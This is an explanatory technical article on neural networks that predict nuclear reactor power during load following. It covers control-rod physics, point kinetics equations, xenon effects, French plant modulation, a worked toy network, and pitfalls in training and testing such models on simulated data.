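# Neural networks that predict reactor power during load changes, and their use in supporting operators

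## How reactors change power and what a predictive network does

A neural network that predicts reactor power is a computer model that takes readings from a nuclear reactor, such as the positions of its control rods, and estimates the reactor's power, usually the power it will reach after some change. Engineers fit the model to examples from a real plant's records or from a simulation. Each estimate then requires only some multiplications and additions, so it takes milliseconds. The model's proposed use is in an operator-support system, which is software that informs or advises the people at the controls but leaves the decision and the action to them.

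Such a model can help because knowing a control rod's position is not enough to predict where the reactor's power will settle. The rod finishes moving in seconds, but the effects of the move appear over anything from a fraction of a second to a couple of days, and several of them counteract the change that caused them.

### From rod to power

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases heat and two or three more neutrons. Power stays level when, on average, exactly one of those neutrons splits another nucleus. The others leak out of the core or end up in material that does not split. A control rod is made of such material, rich in boron or another strong neutron absorber, and a motor slides it into or out of the core. Pushing the rod in leaves fewer neutrons to split the fuel, so power falls, while pulling it out leaves more, so power starts to rise.

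Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is from exactly sustaining itself. It is positive when power is rising and negative when it is falling. Rod worth is the reactivity a rod adds or removes as it moves. A centimetre of movement changes reactivity more near the middle of the core, where neutrons are plentiful, than at either end.

*Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy (DOE) training text for plant staff, gives an example of how neutron numbers grow. If each generation is 0.2 percent larger than the last, 1,000 neutrons become 1,105 after 50 generations. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear at the instant of fission, and in a water-cooled core they live for about 20 millionths of a second. If these were the only neutrons, the 50 generations would take a thousandth of a second, and the number of neutrons would grow more than 20,000-fold in a tenth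 of a second.

Real reactors are manageable because a few neutrons come late. Some fragments of split nuclei release a neutron only when they decay, and *Reactor Kinetics*, a set of lecture slides, gives these fragments half-lives from 0.2 seconds to a minute. The late share is small, about 0.65 percent for uranium-235. But as long as reactivity stays below that share, the chain reaction cannot grow without the latecomers and has to wait for them. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) credits this dependence with making the rate of change of power controllable at all. Engineers use the delayed share as a unit and call it a dollar. An excess of 0.2 percent is then worth about 30 cents, and it produces a quick jump in power followed by a climb over tens of seconds. At one dollar the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves and the millisecond arithmetic returns. (The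 standard equations for all this are the point kinetics equations, which treat the core as a single point.)

The power eventually levels off because reactivity falls as the core warms. The fuel heats up first, and its uranium-238 nuclei vibrate faster and capture neutrons over a wider range of energies, which lowers reactivity immediately. The water around the fuel warms some seconds later. Warmer water is less dense, so it slows neutrons less effectively, and fast neutrons are less likely to split uranium-235, so reactivity drops further. This second effect depends on the proportion of water to fuel, which designers choose so that warming reduces reactivity. DOE points out that only the fuel effect helps in the first seconds of a sudden surge. Without further intervention, the reactor settles at a higher power, where the reactivity lost to heat equals the reactivity gained from the rod.

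In a power station, the turbine also affects reactor power. The pressurized water reactor is the most widely used type, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019). It has two separate water loops. One carries heat out of the core under high pressure, and the other picks up that heat in a steam generator, boils, and drives the turbine. In steady operation, the core has to make exactly as much heat as the steam carries off. Opening the steam valves therefore cools the water that returns to the core, and cooler water adds reactivity. In one of DOE's worked examples, a drop of 5 °F (just under 3 °C) adds 0.041 percent, or about 6 cents. Power rises even though the rods haven't moved. The rods and boric acid dissolved in the water then bring the temperatures back to their intended values.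 A network that receives rod positions but no data from the steam side therefore lacks information about a large part of what causes power to change.

The slowest of these effects comes from xenon-135, a gas that strongly absorbs neutrons. Most of it forms when iodine-135, a fission product, decays with a half-life of about 6.6 hours. Xenon-135 disappears by decaying, with a half-life of about 9.1 hours, and by absorbing neutrons. When operators cut power, fewer neutrons remain to destroy the xenon, while iodine left over from the higher power keeps producing it. Xenon builds up for several hours and lowers reactivity, then declines over the next day or two. A rise in power causes the opposite sequence. After reducing a reactor to half power, operators must therefore keep adjusting rods or boron to hold it there.

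### Load following in France

Most utilities prefer to run nuclear plants at steady full power, which is the most economical and technically simple way to operate them, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Technical and Economic Aspects of Load Following with Nuclear Power Plants* (2021). France can't run all its reactors this way because they supply around 70 percent of its electricity, so some have to reduce power when demand falls or solar output rises. Raising and lowering a plant's output to match demand on the grid is called load following.

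EDF, which runs the French reactors, gives the most detailed current account of modulation in its *Etude sur la modulation* (2026). EDF uses the term to mean running an available reactor below its maximum power, or stopping it, to suit the grid or save fuel. According to EDF, modulation reduced output by 15 terawatt-hours in 2019, more than 30 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. French reactors generated 373.0 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the national grid operator, RTE, so they held back about one unit of electricity for every eleven they delivered. EDF expects 42.5 terawatt-hours of modulation in 2028.

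In 2000, French reactors mostly reduced power at night. By 2024, a second, larger dip in output had appeared between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., when solar panels produce most. Each reactor must by contract be able to make two deep reductions a day. Going from full power to 20 percent takes about half an hour, at a usual rate of 30 megawatts per minute for the 900-megawatt reactors and 40 for the larger ones. Below 20 percent, not all the automatic controls can stay engaged. Reactors that help hold the grid's frequency at 50 hertz also make continuous smaller adjustments, within 80 megawatts either way.

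France takes load following unusually far, but other countries have done it too. When Germany still had reactors, NEA News described both French and German plants making one or two large power changes a day. European utilities ask that new designs be able to cycle daily between 50 and 100 percent power.

Reactors cannot always use their full power range. In the last third of a fuel cycle, the water holds little boron, so diluting it further has less effect and the lowest permissible power gradually rises. Near the very end, the rods have to stay out of the core except for shutdowns and restarts, which rules out scheduled power changes. In 2024, for the first time, several reactors had to limit their modulation after months of repeated reductions, because safety studies cap the time that fuel may spend at low power with rods inserted. A network trained on plant records from the first months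 of a cycle will therefore be applied to a rather different core a year later.

### In the control room

The grid operator can ask for a change with as little as 20 minutes' notice. The crew uses that time to plan the change, have the plan validated, share it among themselves and hold a briefing just before they start. The shift manager may ask for a postponement if the team is not ready. EDF treats every manoeuvre as unique, because the size, the duration, the wear of the fuel and the preceding manoeuvres all differ. The preceding manoeuvres matter because of the half-lives of iodine and xenon. With two deep reductions a day, each new one begins before the xenon from the previous one has settled. Even changing the hour at which power is due to come back up alters the reactivity that the crew will find.

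During the change, the axial power difference causes more trouble than total power. This is the gap between the power made in the upper and lower halves of the core, and the crew must monitor it. Rods enter from the top and push power toward the bottom. Xenon then builds up unevenly, and the imbalance can begin to swing slowly between the two halves. Operators use the regulating rods and the boron concentration to hold the difference near a target, within limits set by the plant's technical specifications. They must decide how much to rely on rods, which act fast but distort the power distribution, and how much on boron, which acts evenly but slowly and produces liquid waste. On the 900-megawatt reactors, which have narrower limits, two deep reductions in quick succession can force a crew to stop at an intermediate power and wait for the core to stabilize before returning to full output.

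EDF is testing a tool at its Cattenom plant that lets operators simulate a manoeuvre before they carry it out. The company puts the cost of developing and deploying it at 4 million euros, and describes it as a simulator without mentioning a neural network. The tool is good evidence that operators want to predict the effects of their actions. A neural network would have to improve on it, and a crew with 20 minutes in hand can wait for an ordinary simulation to finish. Predictions that take milliseconds become useful when someone wants to compare hundreds of possible plans or update the prediction continuously while the rods are moving. Predicting total power alone would give a French crew only part of what it needs, because the schedule already fixes the power. The crew has to work out how to reach that power while keeping the axial difference within its limits.

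### A small network, worked through

The feedforward network is about the simplest kind of neural network. Numbers enter on one side, pass through one or more layers and leave on the other side, with no loops and no memory of earlier inputs. Each unit in a layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through an activation function. El-Sefy, Yosri and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial neural network for predicting nuclear power plant dynamic behaviors*, write one layer as

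O = f(XW + b)

where X stands for the inputs, W for the weights, b for the biases and O for the outputs. Their f is the sigmoid, f(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Without some such bend, stacking layers would achieve nothing, since the whole network would still draw straight lines, and a rod whose worth varies along its travel does not fit a straight line.

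Suppose an operator plans to leave rod A 60 percent withdrawn and rod B 50 percent withdrawn in a reactor at 70 percent of full power. The inputs are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. The toy network has two hidden units and one output unit, with weights invented for the example.

Hidden unit 1 computes (2 × 0.60) + (1 × 0.50) + (1 × 0.70) − 1.4 = 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.731.

For hidden unit 2, (−1 × 0.60) − (2 × 0.50) + (1 × 0.70) + 0.4 = −0.5, and the sigmoid of −0.5 is 0.378.

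Output, with no sigmoid: (0.8 × 0.731) − (0.4 × 0.378) + 0.35 = 0.784.

The network predicts 78.4 percent of full power. If the operator considers withdrawing rod A to 70 percent instead, the same calculation gives 82.3 percent. Each prediction takes eight multiplications and a little other arithmetic.

The network's calculation does not account for xenon. Its three inputs can be the same whether the reactor has been at 70 percent for two days or came down from full power four hours ago. The network then predicts 78.4 percent in both cases, although the real reactor will generally reach a different power in each. Fixing this requires additional inputs rather than more training. Boron concentration, water temperatures or the power over the past day could supply the missing information, if the plant records them.

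The network starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them through training. It first makes a prediction for an example whose correct answer is known. A loss function then measures the error. El-Sefy and colleagues use the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predicted and true values. An algorithm called backpropagation works backward from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces it. Training repeats these steps thousands of times.

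A network with enough weights can overfit, meaning that it memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. Engineers therefore divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to decide when to stop training, and the test set, which is kept out of training, to measure the network's performance. El-Sefy and colleagues randomly divided 57,024 samples into these sets in proportions of 70, 15 and 15 percent. Each sample was one second of an 80-second simulated transient (a transient is any change of a reactor from one state to another). A random division can put second 41 of a transient in the test set and seconds 40 and 42 in the training set, so the network only needs to interpolate between neighbours. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training and makes the results look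 too good. Holding back whole transients is safer, and El-Sefy and colleagues also tested their finished network on new transients.

For reporting accuracy, many studies use the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / |yᵢ|

Here yᵢ is the true value in case i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and n is the number of cases. If the toy reactor settles at 80 percent, the prediction of 78.4 misses by 1.6 points, and 1.6 divided by 80 is an error of 2 percent. MAPE is easy to read but can mislead. A miss of 2 points counts as 2.5 percent when the true power is 80 and as 10 percent when it is 20, and near shutdown the percentage can become very large. The average also hides rare failures. If a model built to predict power changes is perfect for 95 readings at steady power and wrong by 20 percent for the 5 readings during a change, its MAPE is only 1 percent.

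### Three jobs that share the word "predict"

The literature has used "predict" loosely from early on. Roh, Cheon and Chang (1991) proposed a back-propagation network, the kind described above, "for the prediction of thermal power in nuclear power plants". Their case studies concentrated on steady operation at high power, and they reported that the network estimated thermal power precisely and coped with noisy, incomplete or faulty signals. The work was useful for instrumentation but provides very little information about how power changes after someone moves a rod. In their review *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that other early studies also aimed at single quantities such as power or temperature. They find a surge of publications since 2020 and call the research on machine learning in the field "somewhat fragmented".

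Roh and colleagues built a model best described as a virtual sensor, which estimates the present value of one measurement from others taken at the same time. It can replace a broken instrument or reveal one that has begun to drift, but it does not predict future values. The network of El-Sefy and colleagues is closer to a virtual sensor than its title suggests, since reactor power is among its five inputs and its outputs are fuel temperature and steam pressure. Accurate estimates of those outputs are not evidence that a network can predict power.

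A time-series forecast uses readings from the past seconds or minutes to estimate the course of power over the next ones. How far ahead it reaches is its forecast horizon, and its accuracy means little unless that horizon is known. If a 1,300-megawatt reactor reduces power at the usual French rate of 40 megawatts per minute, a forecast that simply repeats the last reading will be wrong by 0.05 percent of full power after one second, by 3 percent after a minute and by about 30 percent after ten minutes. A model with an error of 0.1 percent at one second would therefore be worse than repeating the last reading, while one with an error of 3 percent at ten minutes could be quite useful. A forecast also has to account for actions that have not happened yet. Unless the planned rod movement is among its inputs, the model can only continue the present trend.

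The toy network above does the remaining job, end-state prediction. It takes the present state and a planned change and returns the power at which the reactor will settle. Of the three jobs, this is the closest to the question an operator has before moving a rod. It is also the easiest for the network, which has to produce only one number. That number leaves out the path, which can matter because power may overshoot before settling at an acceptable level. "Settle" also has to be defined before anyone can score the prediction. Half a minute after a rod movement, the prompt jump is over, but some of the delayed neutrons and the warming of the water are still changing the power. A few minutes later power may look flat, but xenon will keep changing it for another day or two unless an operator or an automatic controller intervenes. In that case, the recorded end state is partly a result of the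 intervention.

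## What reactor physics says about predicting power

Reactor physicists predicted power long before anyone trained a neural network to do it. Their standard tool is a small set of equations that a laptop can solve in milliseconds. The equations show which information a prediction needs and what goes wrong when some of it is missing. A neural network has to outperform them to be worth installing.

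### The point kinetics equations

The equations keep track of the neutrons in the core and of the fission fragments that release the delayed ones. Physicists call these fragments precursors and sort them into six groups by half-life. One equation covers the neutrons and six more cover the precursors:

dn/dt = ((ρ − β) / Λ) n + Σ λᵢCᵢ

dCᵢ/dt = (βᵢ / Λ) n − λᵢCᵢ, for i = 1 to 6

- n is the number of neutrons in the core. Power is proportional to it, so n can stand for power, and dn/dt is the rate at which power changes.
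- ρ is reactivity.
- β is the delayed fraction of the neutrons, and βᵢ is the part of it that comes from group i.
- Λ is the average time between one generation of prompt neutrons and the next. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kinetics*, a set of lecture slides, puts it at 50 millionths of a second for a typical water-cooled reactor.
- Cᵢ is the number of precursors in group i.
- λᵢ is the decay constant of group i, which is the fraction of its precursors that decay per second.

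In a reactor at steady power, ρ is zero, the first term of the neutron equation is negative, and neutrons from decaying precursors exactly offset it. Pulling out a rod raises ρ and upsets that balance.

*Reactor Physics* (Garland) derives the equations by assuming that the distribution of power through the core keeps the same shape as total power rises and falls. Moving a real control rod changes that shape slightly, so the equations are approximate, but engineers still use them. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a live computer model of Purdue University's research reactor that uses these equations whenever measured power changes by more than 0.5 percent per second.

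### From a rod move to a forecast

With the six groups merged into one, a few lines of algebra give a usable forecast. There is now a single precursor stock C with a single decay constant λ:

dn/dt = ((ρ − β) / Λ) n + λC

dC/dt = (β / Λ) n − λC

Before the rod moves, nothing changes, so the second equation gives λC = (β / Λ) n₀, where n₀ is the starting power. Now the rod moves and reactivity steps from zero to ρ, somewhere below β. The prompt neutrons adjust within about a hundredth of a second. The precursors have had no time to respond, so λC keeps its old value. Power therefore jumps to the level n₁ at which the first equation balances again:

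0 = ((ρ − β) / Λ) n₁ + (β / Λ) n₀, so n₁ / n₀ = β / (β − ρ)

The prompt jump multiplies power by 1 / (1 − r), where r = ρ / β is the reactivity in dollars.

From then on the neutron equation stays very nearly in balance, which means that power rises only as fast as the precursor stock does. Putting the balanced value, n = ΛλC / (β − ρ), into the second equation gives

dC/dt = (λρ / (β − ρ)) C

A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially. The stable period T is the time it takes to multiply by e, about 2.72:

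T = (β − ρ) / (λρ) = (1 − r) / (λr)

Jump and growth together make the forecast:

n(t) / n₀ ≈ (1 / (1 − r)) × e^(t / T)

MIT OpenCourseWare derives the same formula from the exact solution, which has a second exponential that decays in a fraction of a second. According to the same source, the formula does not hold for large changes in reactivity. The predicted jump grows without limit as r approaches one dollar.

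Suppose an operator withdraws a rod by an amount worth +0.10 dollar, and λ is 0.08 per second. Power jumps by a factor of 1 / 0.90 = 1.11, then rises with a period of 0.90 / (0.08 × 0.10), or about 112 seconds. If nothing warms up, power is 1.21 times its starting level after 10 seconds and 1.89 times after 60 seconds.

If the rod is worth 0.11 dollar instead, the period shortens to 101 seconds, and power reaches 1.24 times its initial value at 10 seconds and 2.03 times at 60 seconds. A forecast based on 0.10 dollar is then off by 1 percent just after the jump, 2 percent at 10 seconds and 7 percent at 60 seconds. The error keeps growing because the period is in the exponent, and it would reach 36 percent by five minutes.

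The decay constant is as questionable as the rod worth. BRIN, Indonesia's national research agency, tabulates the six groups of delayed-neutron precursors for uranium-235, with an average delay of 13.04 seconds. The customary decay constant of 0.08 per second is the reciprocal of that delay, 0.077, rounded up. But when power rises, the short-lived precursors adjust first and the long-lived ones lag, so a plain average underestimates how quickly the reactor responds. The IAEA suggests about 0.1 for rising power and 0.05 for falling power. Solving all six groups with BRIN's constants gives an even faster rise.

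| Calculation | Just after the jump | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One group, +0.10 dollar, λ = 0.08 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.89 |
| One group, +0.11 dollar, λ = 0.08 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 2.03 |
| One group, +0.10 dollar, λ = 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 2.16 |
| Six groups, +0.10 dollar | 1.11 | 1.34 | 2.35 |

(Power as a multiple of its starting level, with no heating.)

At 60 seconds the textbook shortcut is about 19 percent too low, a larger error than the mistaken rod worth caused. The shortcut helps explain the reactor's behaviour but is useful for little else. Using six delayed-neutron groups instead adds almost no computing time.

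Power also cannot fall as fast as it can rise. After a shutdown, the longest-lived precursors keep supplying neutrons, and the IAEA calculates that after the first sharp drop, power falls with a period of about 80 seconds, however much absorber the operators insert. A network trained mostly on power increases has few or no examples of this slow decline in its training data.

Errors in rod worth occur at real reactors and can be much larger than 10 percent. In *Physics-Informed Recurrent Neural Networks to Predict Reactor Operations*, Palmer, Stewart and Shields (2025) applied the six-group equations to a 5-watt teaching reactor at Idaho State University, taking the constants from a detailed simulation of its core. The equations overpredicted power until the researchers multiplied the reactivity by a factor between 0.75 and 0.80. They attribute this to a bias in the simulation. For the fine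 control rod, which does most of the adjusting, the simulation gave a worth of $0.52. The real worth was $0.42, or 0.81 times the simulated value, which is close to the factor they applied.

### What one set of readings leaves out

No instrument counts precursors. They can be calculated only from the past, and Garland writes the stock in each group as a sum over all earlier power:

Cᵢ(t) = (βᵢ / Λ) ∫ n(t′) e^(−λᵢ(t − t′)) dt′

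Each past moment t′ contributes in proportion to the power at that moment, and this contribution decays at the group's own rate. Two reactors with identical readings but different power histories can therefore behave differently afterwards.

If the operator in the example above pushes the rod back to its starting position after 60 seconds, the six-group equations predict that power drops at once from 2.35 to 2.11 times its original level. Reactivity is zero again, but power keeps falling for several minutes and settles at about 1.79. This happens because the minute of rising power filled the short-lived precursor groups nearly to their new level but not the long-lived ones, and the groups take time to come back into balance. A second reactor that has run steadily at 2.11 for an hour, with its rods in the same place, stays at 2.11. The two reactors show the same power and rod positions just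 after the first one's rod is returned, but a few minutes later their powers differ by 15 percent.

A feedforward network that receives only the present readings must give both reactors the same forecast, just as the three-input toy network could not account for xenon. The simplest fix is to add past values of power and rod position as inputs. The slowest precursor group has a half-life of just under a minute, so five minutes of history captures nearly all of that group's effect. Palmer and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries some memory from one time step to the next, but still added running statistics of rod position and reactivity over the past 3, 30 and 300 seconds to its training data.

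A model can also use a condensed form of the reactor's history. Garland shows how to run the equations backwards to calculate the reactivity at each moment from a record of power, and that single number is a very informative input. At Purdue, Theos and colleagues use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that runs the kinetics equations alongside the reactor and corrects their results with each new power reading. It continuously estimates the precursors, which nobody can measure.

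### At low power, rod positions do not fix the end state

End-state prediction estimates only where power settles once the precursors have evened out. At very low power, it does worse than a short forecast, even though it would seem to avoid these difficulties.

A reactor whose chain reaction exactly sustains itself is called critical, and as *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004) notes, a reactor may be critical at any power level. Nothing in the point kinetics equations prefers one steady power to another. If ρ is zero and the precursors are in balance, a milliwatt is as steady as a megawatt. Where power ends up depends on what happened on the way, and adding the seven equations together shows how. The precursor terms cancel, and for a change that begins and ends in steady operation the result is

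n_end = n_start + (1 / τ) ∫ r n dt

where τ is the average delay of 13 seconds and r is the reactivity in dollars at each moment of the change. The rod's final position does not appear, except that it must bring r back to zero.

If the operator withdraws the rod enough to add ten cents of reactivity, waits, and then returns it to its original position, the power at which the reactor settles depends on the length of the wait. It settles at about 1.2 times its original power after a wait of 20 seconds, 1.8 times after 60 seconds, and 3.3 times after two minutes. The starting power and the initial and final rod positions are the same in all three cases.

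A network trained on such cases with only those inputs has three correct outputs for the same input values. Training that minimizes the mean squared error drives its prediction toward their average (2.1 if the cases are equally common), which is wrong for all three. To predict better, the network also needs the duration of the withdrawal or, better still, the rod's position over time. The power range of the training examples is worth checking for any end-state network, including the one that researchers tested on logs from the Missouri research reactor.

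If the operator leaves the rod out at low power, power keeps climbing until the reactor begins to warm up. A question in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Generic Fundamentals Examination Question Bank* (2020) tests trainee operators on this. In the question, a reactor is critical far below the power at which it produces noticeable heat, and the operator withdraws rods for 20 seconds. The correct answer is that power rises until it settles slightly above that threshold.

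The water around the Idaho State reactor stays at room temperature at every power level, so Palmer and colleagues had no useful temperature reading to give their network.

### Heat gives the reactor somewhere to settle

At higher power, the fuel and water warm enough to reduce reactivity, an effect the bare equations leave out. Suppose, for illustration, that each additional 1 percent of full power reduces reactivity by 2 cents through this heating. A 10-cent rod withdrawal then raises power by 5 points before heating cancels it. A reactor at 60 percent settles at 65 percent, whether the rod took ten seconds or a minute to move. With this feedback, the starting power and the rod positions are enough to determine the power at which the reactor settles, as long as xenon has not had time to change.

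Feedback also limits forecast errors. If the rod is really worth 11 cents, the reactor settles 5.5 points higher instead of 5, and the forecast is off by half a point. Without feedback, the same mistake grew to 7 percent in a minute and was still growing. An accuracy figure from one power range therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold in another, since a network may score well at high power largely because of feedback.

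Measurements from the HTTR, a 30-megawatt gas-cooled reactor in Japan, show how the response depends on the starting point and the path. *Determination of Reactivity and Neutron Flux Using Modified Neural Network for HTGR* (Subekti, Kudo and colleagues, 2017) reports 17 withdrawal conditions for the reactor's central control rods. A slow withdrawal of about 20 millimetres raised the neutron flux, which tracks power, by 2.2 percentage points from a starting power of 29 percent, 3.4 points from 51 percent, and 4.0 points from 60 percent. Each increase was about 7 percent of the starting level, roughly as expected if a rod movement multiplies power rather than adding a fixed amount.

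The speed of the rods also mattered. At 60 percent power, a withdrawal of about 40 millimetres raised the flux by 6.6 points when the rods took 28 seconds to move and by 8.2 points when they took 10. The slower movement gave the fuel time to warm, which cancelled part of the reactivity before the rods stopped. The peak, which matters to an operator who has to stay below a limit, therefore depends on how the rods move, even at a power where the final level may not.

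Subekti and colleagues built their network around these facts. Its inputs are the starting power, the change in rod position over ten successive intervals up to 30 seconds back, and its own previous outputs. It was less accurate outside the conditions in its training data. When they trained it only on tests at 9 and 15 megawatts, it made a significant error on the largest fast rod withdrawal at 18 megawatts.

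In a power station, whether the reactor settles 5 points higher also depends on the steam flow to the turbine. If the turbine valves hold that flow constant, the surplus heat warms the water until feedback brings power back close to its starting level. The rod move then raises the temperature but hardly changes the final power.

### Xenon and fuel wear move the target

Like those of precursors, the amounts of xenon and its parent iodine depend on past power, and the plant's ordinary instruments do not measure them. Xenon and iodine have half-lives of hours rather than seconds, so they affect power over longer periods. According to the IAEA, in a reactor at stable power, iodine decay supplies about 95 percent of the xenon and fission supplies the rest, while neutron absorption accounts for about 80 percent of xenon removal and decay for the other 20 percent.

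Those figures allow a rough calculation for a step from 100 to 50 percent power. Neutron absorption by xenon halves at once, while the iodine formed at full power keeps decaying into xenon. The xenon level rises by about 29 percent over the first five hours, then falls over the next day or two to 83 percent of its original value. At the same rod position and the same 50 percent power reading, xenon can therefore take away about 1.5 times as much reactivity five hours after the change as it does two days after.

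Two days of past power readings should be enough to account for xenon, because about 8 percent of the original iodine remains after 24 hours and less than 1 percent after 48 hours. Hourly averages would probably be detailed enough. A forecast for the next ten seconds does not need this history, because xenon barely changes in that time and its present effect is already reflected in the rod position at which the reactor is critical.

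Over months, uranium-235 burns away and plutonium builds up in the fuel. Plutonium yields fewer delayed neutrons, so the delayed fraction β falls, and a dollar, the reactivity equal to β, becomes smaller. A rod move that adds 0.065 percent in reactivity is worth 10 cents when β is 0.65 percent, but 13 cents when β has fallen to 0.50 percent. The one-group formula then gives a power after one minute of 2.36 times the starting value instead of 1.89. The rod's reactivity worth also changes, because fuel in the middle of the core wears out fastest and power spreads toward the ends and edges.

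A network cannot infer these changes from the last few minutes of readings. It needs the fuel's burnup (the energy already extracted per tonne) or a stand-in such as boron concentration, and training examples from the whole cycle.

### Which inputs, and which model to beat

Forecasts further ahead need more inputs. Each forecast needs the inputs in its own row of the table and usually those in the rows above it.

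| Forecast horizon | What mainly shapes power | Inputs to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under a second | Prompt jump | Present power, rod positions, planned rod movement |
| Seconds to a few minutes | Precursors, fuel temperature | Power and rod positions over the past five minutes, temperatures |
| Minutes to an hour | Water temperature, steam demand | Steam flow, planned turbine load, boron changes |
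| Hours to two days | Iodine and xenon | Power over the past two days, planned power and boron |
| Weeks to months | Fuel wear | Burnup, boron concentration |

Burnup is the exception to the order because a network used for a whole fuel cycle needs it as an input at every forecast horizon. Burnup barely changes during a ten-second forecast, but the forecast depends on the rod worth and the delayed neutron fraction, which both depend on burnup.

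Point kinetics is the natural baseline for a neural network because it uses the same inputs and already contains the physics of the first few minutes. It is also fast, with only seven equations in a single time variable, so a network has to improve on its accuracy. Speed, the usual argument for neural networks, is an advantage over detailed simulation. Theos and colleagues report that one kind of full-core calculation takes about 2 hours on computing clusters and another takes 8.6 hours.

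For a fair comparison between a neural network and point kinetics, the network's training data should first be used to fit the rod worth, the heat feedback and perhaps the delayed neutron fraction in the point kinetics model. The uncorrected point kinetics model of the Idaho State reactor would have been easy to outperform, but one scaling factor removed much of its error. The Idaho State network's average error of 4.1 to 4.4 percent does not show whether it predicts power better than point kinetics, because its inputs included a second measurement of power. That input makes the network closer to a virtual sensor than to a forecast, and is also why its accuracy barely changed when the researchers altered the scaling factor.

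A network could still improve on point kinetics. The IAEA describes how one control rod reduces the number of neutrons around it, so that a second rod nearby is worth less than it would be alone and a distant one is worth more. Reactivity is an input to point kinetics, so an engineer has to supply a worth for each combination of rods, whereas a network can fit these interactions from records. A network can also fit instrument drift and steam-side behaviour that nobody has written an equation for. Engineers can also combine the two approaches, by training a network to predict only the error in point kinetics or by building the equations into the training, as physics-informed networks do.

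Point kinetics has a more basic limitation as a baseline for crews in French control rooms. It treats the core as a single point, with no upper and lower half, so it cannot forecast the axial power difference. Neural networks that forecast this difference need to outperform a simulation that at least divides the core into layers. Such a simulation takes more computing and more plant data to keep accurate.

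## Networks trained and tested on simulated plants

Most of the networks in the literature have never been given readings from a real reactor. Researchers train each one on output from a simulation and test it on more output from the same simulation. El-Sefy and colleagues did so because of "the lack of actual observations". According to Kwon, Park and Zee (2026), in *Development Strategy for a Hybrid Load-Following Simulation System*, Korea has run its reactors at constant output, so Korean researchers have few records of load following. Kolaja, Jantzen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting and forecasting reactivity and flux using long short-term memory models*, studied a pebble-bed reactor, in which ball-shaped fuel moves slowly through the core. They note that no commercial neutron detector works reliably above 550 °C, which rules out most direct measurements in such a core.

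French plants record routine power changes every day, but severe ones are rare because crews avoid them and automatic protection cuts them short. Simulations can include these severe changes. The largest reactivity change in El-Sefy and colleagues' data is 0.006, or about 92 cents for uranium-235 fuel, which is more than any crew would add on purpose. Simulations also provide quantities that plant instruments do not measure, such as the xenon in each layer of the core.

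Even simulated examples can be hard to produce. Bang and Kim (2026), in *Generating Daily Load-Following Operation Scenarios by using Pre-trained Reinforcement Learning*, wanted examples of a Korean APR1400 reactor going from full power to 50 percent and back. They had a program try random rod movements and kept only the runs in which the imbalance between the two halves of the core stayed well inside its safety limit. This gave them 12,312 hourly data points, but they concede that the remaining runs were simple and similar. Because they discarded the other runs, a network trained on this data has hardly any examples of a manoeuvre going wrong.

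### Fuel temperature over 80 seconds

The 2021 study by El-Sefy and colleagues illustrates the older approach. They simulated a pressurized water reactor with values taken from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. They disturbed it in four ways, by changing the reactivity, the steam valve, or the temperature of the water entering either the core or the steam generator. Each disturbance came in eight sizes, which makes 32 transients. The researchers ran each transient 5,000 times with slightly different plant parameters and kept 11 representative runs of each. Each run has 81 time steps, so the data contain 28,512 time steps in all. The reported total of 57,024 samples counts the two outputs, fuel temperature and steam pressure, separately.

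The network had one hidden layer of 4, 8 or 11 units. El-Sefy and colleagues compared eight training algorithms, which adjust the network's weights, and repeated each training 100 times. The two simplest algorithms never converged. The best result, from Levenberg–Marquardt with 11 hidden units, had a mean squared error of 83 for fuel temperature in °F, which is a typical error of about 9 °F (5 °C). The worst algorithm that converged had a typical error of about 17 °F. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered more than the number of hidden units.

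They then tested the best network on five new transients. Its largest error was 1.6 percent, in fuel temperature, at the very start of a reactivity increase. The size of each disturbance fell between sizes in the training data. For example, the steam valve opened by 7.5 percent, and the training data included 5 and 10 percent. The test therefore shows that the network can interpolate, but not how well it predicts the effects of disturbances larger than those it was trained on.

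Reactor power is one of the network's five inputs, so someone would have to forecast power before the network could forecast anything. The network's speed may also matter little to an operator who wants one answer. El-Sefy and colleagues compare a few seconds for the network with 15 to 20 minutes for the simulation, but if those minutes cover all 5,000 runs of a transient, a single run takes about a fifth of a second, and the operator would not notice the difference.

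### Splitting by second or by transient

El-Sefy and colleagues assigned individual seconds to the training and test sets at random, which causes data leakage. About 91 percent of the test seconds have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and about half have both neighbours there. A method that averaged the neighbouring values would score well on this test without any information about reactors.

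In this case the leakage probably did little harm. A network with five inputs, 11 hidden units and two outputs has only 90 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorize 28,512 moments, and the errors on the new transients were also small. The same split is much riskier with a network that has hundreds of thousands of weights. (Enlarging a data set with slightly altered copies of real records creates the same problem if the copies and originals end up on different sides of the split.)

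Splitting the data by whole transient tests whether the network can handle a manoeuvre when it has seen no part of it. This test can still be too lenient if near-copies of the held-back transient remain in the training data. El-Sefy and colleagues' data contain 11 versions of each transient, so all 11 have to be held back together. Holding back every run of the largest size, or every run of one of the four kinds of disturbance, would test extrapolation.

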